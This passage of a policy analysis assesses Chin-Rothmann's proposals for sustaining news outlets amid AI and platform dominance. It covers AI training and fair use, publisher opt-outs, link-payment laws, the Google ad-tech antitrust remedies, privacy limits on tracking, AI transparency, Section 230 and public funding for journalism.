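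Public Knowledge, a Washington group that campaigns for an open internet, defends fair use in the Times case. It argues that copyright has long allowed people to analyse published work and learn from it, and that stronger copyright is the wrong remedy for AI's effects on creative work. If every developer needed licences, the largest companies could afford them, but start-ups, libraries and researchers might not. This is a serious problem for Chin-Rothmann's position, because a rule meant to protect publishers could strengthen the gatekeeper platforms she wants to restrain. Exemptions for research and small developers would reduce that risk. But if AI companies can use news for free, the largest of them keep the full benefit of work that publishers paid for.

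### Why opt-outs put the burden on publishers

AI companies often say that publishers who object to the use of their articles can opt out. Sites usually do this through robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may and may not collect. In September 2023 Google announced a new robots.txt setting for publishers that didn't want their content used to train its AI models. In the notes to Chin-Rothmann's podcast, Courtney Radsch objects that this makes publishers responsible for preventing the use of their work. Compliance is also voluntary, so a content farm's crawler can ignore the file. If reliable outlets opt out, models may learn from worse material and become less accurate.

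OpenAI's defence in the Times case supports her first objection. OpenAI announced its browsing tool in March 2023 and explained how to block it. Times employees discussed the announcement within days, but the newspaper waited nearly a year before blocking the tool. OpenAI now argues that publishers consented to any copies the tool made in the meantime. If the court accepts this, a publisher that misses a technical announcement could lose its legal claim. Large outlets can keep up with such announcements, and by the end of 2023 about 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers. A small newsroom without technical staff is more likely to miss them.

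### Paying for links

Chin-Rothmann's case against compulsory payment for links rests on what happened when governments tried it. Her 2022 CSIS commentary describes several attempts:

- **Germany** gave publishers rights over short excerpts in 2013. Google stopped showing excerpts and photos from their articles, and traffic fell so sharply that even the large publisher Axel Springer waived its fees.
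- **Spain** passed a similar law in 2014, and Google News shut down there. It agreed to return after Spain replaced the law in 2021.
- **France** adopted the European Union's version of the right, and Google reduced French news results to bare links.
- **Australia** passed a news bargaining law in 2021. Facebook blocked news before the vote, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Parliament then changed the bill so that platforms could avoid compulsory arbitration by making their own deals.

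Chin-Rothmann concludes that a platform can avoid laws that require it to pay for news by removing news from its service. When it does pay, it can choose the outlets that attract the most clicks, and those outlets don't have to spend the money on journalists. Publishers also come to depend on the platform for income as well as readers.

The German and Spanish cases support her argument, but France is a weaker example. She dates the French law to 2021, but it passed in 2019. By 2021 the competition authority had ordered Google to negotiate with publishers and fined it €500 million for failing to do so in good faith. Google later signed deals with French publishers. The authority fined it another €250 million in 2024, partly because it had used the publishers' articles to train its chatbot without telling them. A platform can't easily withdraw news if a regulator treats that as an abuse of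 its market power.

Opinion is more divided on Australia's bargaining law. Rod Sims, who led the country's competition regulator when it designed the law, says it produced deals worth more than A$200 million a year. He also disputes that only large publishers benefited, since Google made deals with nearly all eligible publishers. Jason Kint, who leads Digital Content Next, also defends bargaining laws as a way to raise substantial sums for journalism. But in 2024 Meta said it would not renew its Australian deals, which shows the risk of the kind of dependence Chin-Rothmann warned about.

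### Was she right about Canada?

Canada passed its Online News Act in June 2023, shortly before Chin-Rothmann's report came out. The parliamentary budget officer had estimated that news organisations could gain C$329 million a year from the law. Chin-Rothmann warned that they would not receive this money if Google and Meta boycotted the law, as both had threatened to do.

Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August. Google dropped its threat in November and agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. Publishers therefore got about 30% of the forecast sum and lost the readers who had come to them through Meta's platforms. Her warning was right about Meta but wrong about Google. Her objection that payments reward clicks doesn't apply to Google's money, because it goes through one collective that shares it largely according to how many journalists each outlet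 employs.

She also called C$329 million a small fraction of the C$4.9 billion that Canadian news outlets lost from 2010 to 2022. As worded, this compares one year of payments with 12 years of losses, but her report doesn't make clear whether the C$4.9 billion is the total loss or the drop in annual revenue by 2022. If it is the total, the loss averages about C$408 million a year, of which the forecast payment would have covered 81% and Google's C$100 million would cover about 25%. If it is the drop in annual revenue, the comparison is fair, and the forecast payment would have replaced only about 7% of the lost revenue and Google's about 2%.

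### Could bargaining laws cover AI companies?

Chin-Rothmann also warned that compulsory payment for links might encourage search engines to answer questions with AI instead. There is little sign of this so far. Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States, which had no national bargaining law, about five months before it introduced them in Canada and Australia, which did. When Google extended them to Germany, Italy and Spain in March 2025, it left out France, where regulators had enforced payment most aggressively. A payment law could still make AI answers more attractive to a search engine, but competition from chatbots gave Google a strong reason to offer them anyway.

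Sims and Kint think bargaining laws could also apply to AI companies. Chin-Rothmann's main objection is weaker there, because publishers lose readers when Facebook blocks links but lose very few when a chatbot stops using their articles. Google is a harder case because it could punish a publisher in ordinary search for demanding payment for AI answers. In 2020, France's competition authority dealt with a similar threat by ordering that negotiations over excerpts must not affect how Google ranked or displayed publishers' work.

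## What else does she propose to keep news outlets viable?

In her 2022 CSIS commentary, Chin-Rothmann treats the advertising market as the root of the problem, and payment for articles does not change that market. Her proposals on competition and privacy are meant to change it. Her other proposals deal with AI transparency, content moderation and public support for journalism.

### How Google earns money from a publisher's ads

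When someone opens an article, an automated sale takes place before the page finishes loading:

1. The publisher's ad server, the software that manages its ad space, offers the slot for sale. Google owns the leading one, DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP).
2. An exchange runs an auction for the slot. Google owns the largest exchange, AdX.
3. Advertisers bid through buying tools, and Google owns a popular one of those too.
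4. The winner's ad appears, and the companies in between each take a cut.

Google acts for the seller of ad space, who wants a high price, and for the buyer, who wants a low one, and it also runs the auction. In her 2023 CSIS report, Chin-Rothmann traces this position to Google's 2008 purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick. She says it allows Google to take up to 35% of proceeds that would otherwise go to publishers.

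At a total cut of 35%, a publisher receives $6.50 of every $10 an advertiser spends. If competition reduced the cut to 20%, the publisher would receive $8, or 23% more, with the same readership. The gain would usually be smaller, because 35% is her upper figure.

### The US case against Google

In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges. The Justice Department and 17 states wanted the company to sell both its ad exchange, AdX, and its publisher ad server, DFP. In September 2026 she refused to order a sale, calling it "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

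The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026) describes what the judge ordered instead. Google must connect AdX to rival ad servers and to Prebid, open-source software that lets publishers offer an ad slot to several exchanges at once. It must also share data with competitors and stop its buying tool from favouring its own exchange.

Critics doubt that this is enough. In *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, Macpherson (2026) predicts that Google's control will continue. In *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, Montoya (2026) calls the changes a good first step but objects that they last only six years instead of the 15 the government requested. The changes also exempt the tool that large advertisers use.

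Montoya reports that one of the judge's reasons for refusing a sale was that AI could threaten the growth of advertising on ordinary websites. Chin-Rothmann, by contrast, sees the same threat as a reason to restrain Google. The Justice Department has left open the possibility of an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

The European Union might still go further. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, reports that the EU fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology in September 2025, and that the European Commission has said only selling part of the business would solve the problem. But the Commission let Google propose its own remedy first. A year later it had still not ordered a sale, according to Euractiv's *Un an après, l’UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement* (2026).

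### Would rules set in advance work better?

Chin-Rothmann prefers rules that tell dominant platforms beforehand what they may not do, so that regulators don't have to prove years of harm first. Her main example is the EU's Digital Markets Act. Similar US bills stalled over their possible effects on malware prevention and content moderation. The American case against Google supports her complaint about lawsuits, because the court ordered changes to Google's advertising business 18 years after Google bought DoubleClick, the company on which it built that business.

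The European law has been faster but still slow. In the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), regulators found that Google illegally ranked its own services, such as flight and shopping searches, above rivals' services in Google Search. The decision came 28 months after the date from which regulators counted the breach. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* that the fine was €460 million, or 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent company. A penalty that small may not change the company's behaviour unless regulators also enforce the order to stop.

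The decision made no finding on AI Overviews. This points to a weakness in rules set in advance, since lawmakers can't easily list practices that companies haven't invented yet. Britain has tried to avoid the problem by letting its regulator write new rules for a dominant company as its products change.

### Regulators and AI search answers

In June 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features, including AI Overviews. Google must also link clearly to the publishers whose content it uses and let them opt out of fine-tuning, a later stage of training that adjusts a finished model. Google has nine months to comply.

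Two weeks later, in the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), the regulator also ordered Google to rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including inside its AI features. Together, the two orders address publishers' fear that Google would punish them in search for withholding their articles from its AI.

The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025 into whether Google used publishers' work in AI search answers without fair payment or a real chance to refuse, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025). Google has since promised a worldwide opt-out. In July 2026, EU regulators asked publishers whether they would use it, according to The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026).

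Google also launched AI Overviews in France that month. A French press association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for the articles the overviews use (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). In October, five French publisher groups submitted evidence from the launch to the EU investigation, which could end in a fine of up to 10% of Google's annual revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

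An opt-out may do little for a publisher that uses it alone, because Google can answer the same question from another newspaper's article and the reader still has no need to click. The publisher also loses little by withdrawing, since people rarely click the sources in an overview. Publishers would have bargaining power only if many of them withdrew together, or if their reporting was hard to replace. The CMA has said it may take further steps to secure a "fair exchange of value", but it hasn't yet required Google to pay.

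### Would limits on tracking help publishers?

Chin-Rothmann's privacy proposal is meant to reduce the value of the personal data that Google and Meta hold. If companies could no longer track people across the internet, a maker of protein bars might advertise in a local newspaper's sports section instead of targeting Facebook users who read health posts. The newspaper can sell that contextual ad without knowing anything about the reader.

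The potential sums are large, since one per cent of Google and Meta's combined advertising revenue in 2021 was about $3.2 billion, a third of what publicly traded US newspapers earned from advertising in 2020. But the platforms' revenue is worldwide, and advertisers could spend the money on any website with suitable content. Contextual advertising also suits sports pages, where a protein bar company might advertise, better than reports on massacres, which few brands want to appear beside.

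Publishers sell behavioural ads too, so limits on tracking could cost them money. Estimates of how much differ widely:

- Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019), in *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues*, studied sales at a large US media company. Its revenue from an ad was only about 4% higher when the user had a tracking cookie, a small file that lets advertisers recognise the same person on different sites.
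- Google's own 2019 experiment disabled such cookies for randomly chosen visitors to 500 large publishers. Revenue from those visitors fell by 52% on average, and by 62% at news sites.

Google's experiment was randomised, which makes it better evidence of what happens when some users become untrackable. But Google had an interest in the result and, more importantly, advertisers in the experiment could spend their money on people they could still track. A law that limited tracking everywhere would remove that option, so publishers would probably lose less than 52%.

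Ster, the Dutch public broadcaster's advertising company, is a more hopeful example. It stopped using tracking cookies in January 2020, after about 90% of visitors refused tracking. Edelman (2020) reported in Wired that its digital advertising revenue was 61% higher that month than a year before, and 76% higher in February. However, Ster had few trackable visitors left to lose, and it stopped paying many of the intermediaries that had taken a share of each sale. Part of its success may therefore support Chin-Rothmann's argument about competition more than her argument about privacy.

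A badly designed privacy law could help Google. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology companies soon after the EU's general privacy law took effect in 2018, but that Google's relative share grew. Google also learns what people want from their searches, without tracking them on other sites, so Chin-Rothmann's version would also have to restrict what platforms do with data from their own services. The bills she discusses would do some of this by limiting companies to the data they need to provide what a user asked for.

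The United States still has no general privacy law, although about 20 states have passed their own. In CSIS's *Protecting Data Privacy as a Baseline for Responsible AI*, written in 2024, Chin-Rothmann described the latest failure in Congress. A House committee cancelled a session on the American Privacy Rights Act after its drafters had already removed protections against discrimination and a right to opt out of important AI decisions. She wanted a federal law to:

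- make AI developers and users responsible for assessing and reducing privacy risks;
- require them to be open about the data they process and the results;
- define which kinds of AI surveillance are acceptable;
- let people refuse automated decisions and ask for a human review where feasible.

These measures would protect people from AI, but they wouldn't do much for newspapers' advertising. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to helping because it bans targeted ads to children and ads based on sensitive traits such as religion, but it still allows most behavioural advertising to adults.

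### AI transparency and newsroom rules

Chin-Rothmann wants AI developers to publish information about their methods, training sources and error rates. Readers could then judge AI-written text more easily, and advertisers could challenge software that placed their ads on junk sites. She also wants large search engines and social networks to assess how their AI affects journalism, including whether it makes legitimate news harder to find.

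The EU has adopted part of this. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The draft she praised would also have treated the ranking systems of the largest social networks as high-risk, but lawmakers dropped that provision from the final Act. The Digital Services Act partly makes up for this by requiring very large platforms to assess risks to media freedom and pluralism.

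US federal policy has moved away from her proposals. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main AI order in January 2025. But California now requires AI developers to describe their training data.

Chin-Rothmann recommends that newsrooms define clear purposes for using AI, adopt safeguards, and strengthen protection for workers whose jobs it affects. She cites policies that promise human oversight and disclosure of AI-produced content. In a May 2023 survey by the World Association of News Publishers, 49% of newsroom respondents said their newsrooms used language models, but only 20% had formal guidelines.

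A later survey, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Journalism in the AI Era* (2025), found a similar gap among more than 200 journalists, mostly in developing countries. About 82% used AI in their work, and 13% said their newsroom had an official policy. The surveys covered different groups, so they don't show that policies have become rarer.

Union contracts can make such promises enforceable. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that the news site Politico had broken its contract with staff by introducing AI tools without the required notice and human oversight.

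However, people in an experiment by Toff and Simon (2023) trusted articles less when they were labeled as AI-produced, even though they didn't rate them as less accurate. A newsroom that discloses its use of AI may therefore lose trust, while a junk site that hides it doesn't. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation argues that transparency isn't enough because most people know little about how journalists work. It recommends also explaining what the human journalists did. In Toff and Simon's experiment, listing an article's sources largely removed the loss of trust.

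### Content moderation and Section 230

Toxic posts push reliable reporting out of sight and expose journalists to abuse. Chin-Rothmann would amend rather than repeal Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from most liability for what users post.

She argues that platforms would remove far more of their users' posts if Section 230 did not protect them from lawsuits over those posts. Freelancers and new outlets could lose their audiences if platforms decided that only well-known publishers were safe to carry. Reporters would also lose a source of leads. She points to a 2018 law that removed some of the protection to fight sex trafficking and had unintended consequences. Section 230 also protects platforms that host articles on contested subjects, such as abortion.

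She suggests the Digital Services Act as a possible model. It requires platforms to explain their recommendation systems, let users turn off personalised ranking and give approved researchers access to data. EU regulators fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to give researchers that access.

Congress has left Section 230 largely intact, but in 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours of a valid complaint. This would help journalists targeted with such deepfakes, as Rana Ayyub was, but it doesn't make news more visible. Meta ended its US fact-checking programme the same year.

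A US law requiring platforms to promote reliable news would face a constitutional problem, because the Supreme Court indicated in Moody v. NetChoice (2024) that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to display. Someone would also have to decide which outlets were reliable, and a hostile government could use that power against its critics. Rules on transparency and user choice avoid much of this danger, but they give platforms less reason to change what they promote.

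### Tax credits, charity and public money

Chin-Rothmann also suggests tax credits for subscribers, easier access to nonprofit status, and direct public funding where a country's politics allow it. She argues that the market pays for too little journalism because publishers can't charge everyone who benefits from it. When a reporter exposes corruption, for example, everyone in the town benefits, including people who never buy the newspaper.

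Congress considered tax breaks for subscribers, advertisers and news employers in 2020 and 2021, but never voted on them. Some states have since acted, including New York, which in 2024 approved $30 million a year to refund half of a local journalist's wages, up to $25,000 per job. Canada's credit for digital subscribers, one of her examples, expired at the end of 2024. Wage credits serve her goal better, because an outlet receives the money only if it employs journalists.

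Chin-Rothmann suggests relaxing the US rule that forbids nonprofit news outlets to endorse political candidates. Nonprofit status lets an outlet accept tax-deductible donations, and the Texas Observer, a nonprofit, reversed its decision to close in 2023 after supporters gave more than $300,000. She accepts that donations can't sustain the whole industry, since foundations have limited money and relatively few readers pay for news even when they get a subscription in return.

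Direct funding carries the greatest political risk. She notes that the United States spent $3.16 per person on public broadcasting in 2019, compared with $75.89 in France, and that US politicians regularly threatened to cut even that. In July 2025, after President Trump accused the national networks NPR and PBS of bias, Congress cancelled two years of approved funding for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed federal money to local stations. The cut came to about $1.1 billion, or about $1.60 per American a year, and the corporation began to shut down.

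Congress had approved the money two years in advance to protect broadcasters from political pressure. Canada has independent organisations distribute its C$50 million fund for local news. That can stop ministers from choosing which newsrooms receive money, but it can't stop a legislature from ending the fund. Tax credits are harder to use against a particular outlet because every qualifying employer gets the same terms, although politicians still decide who qualifies.
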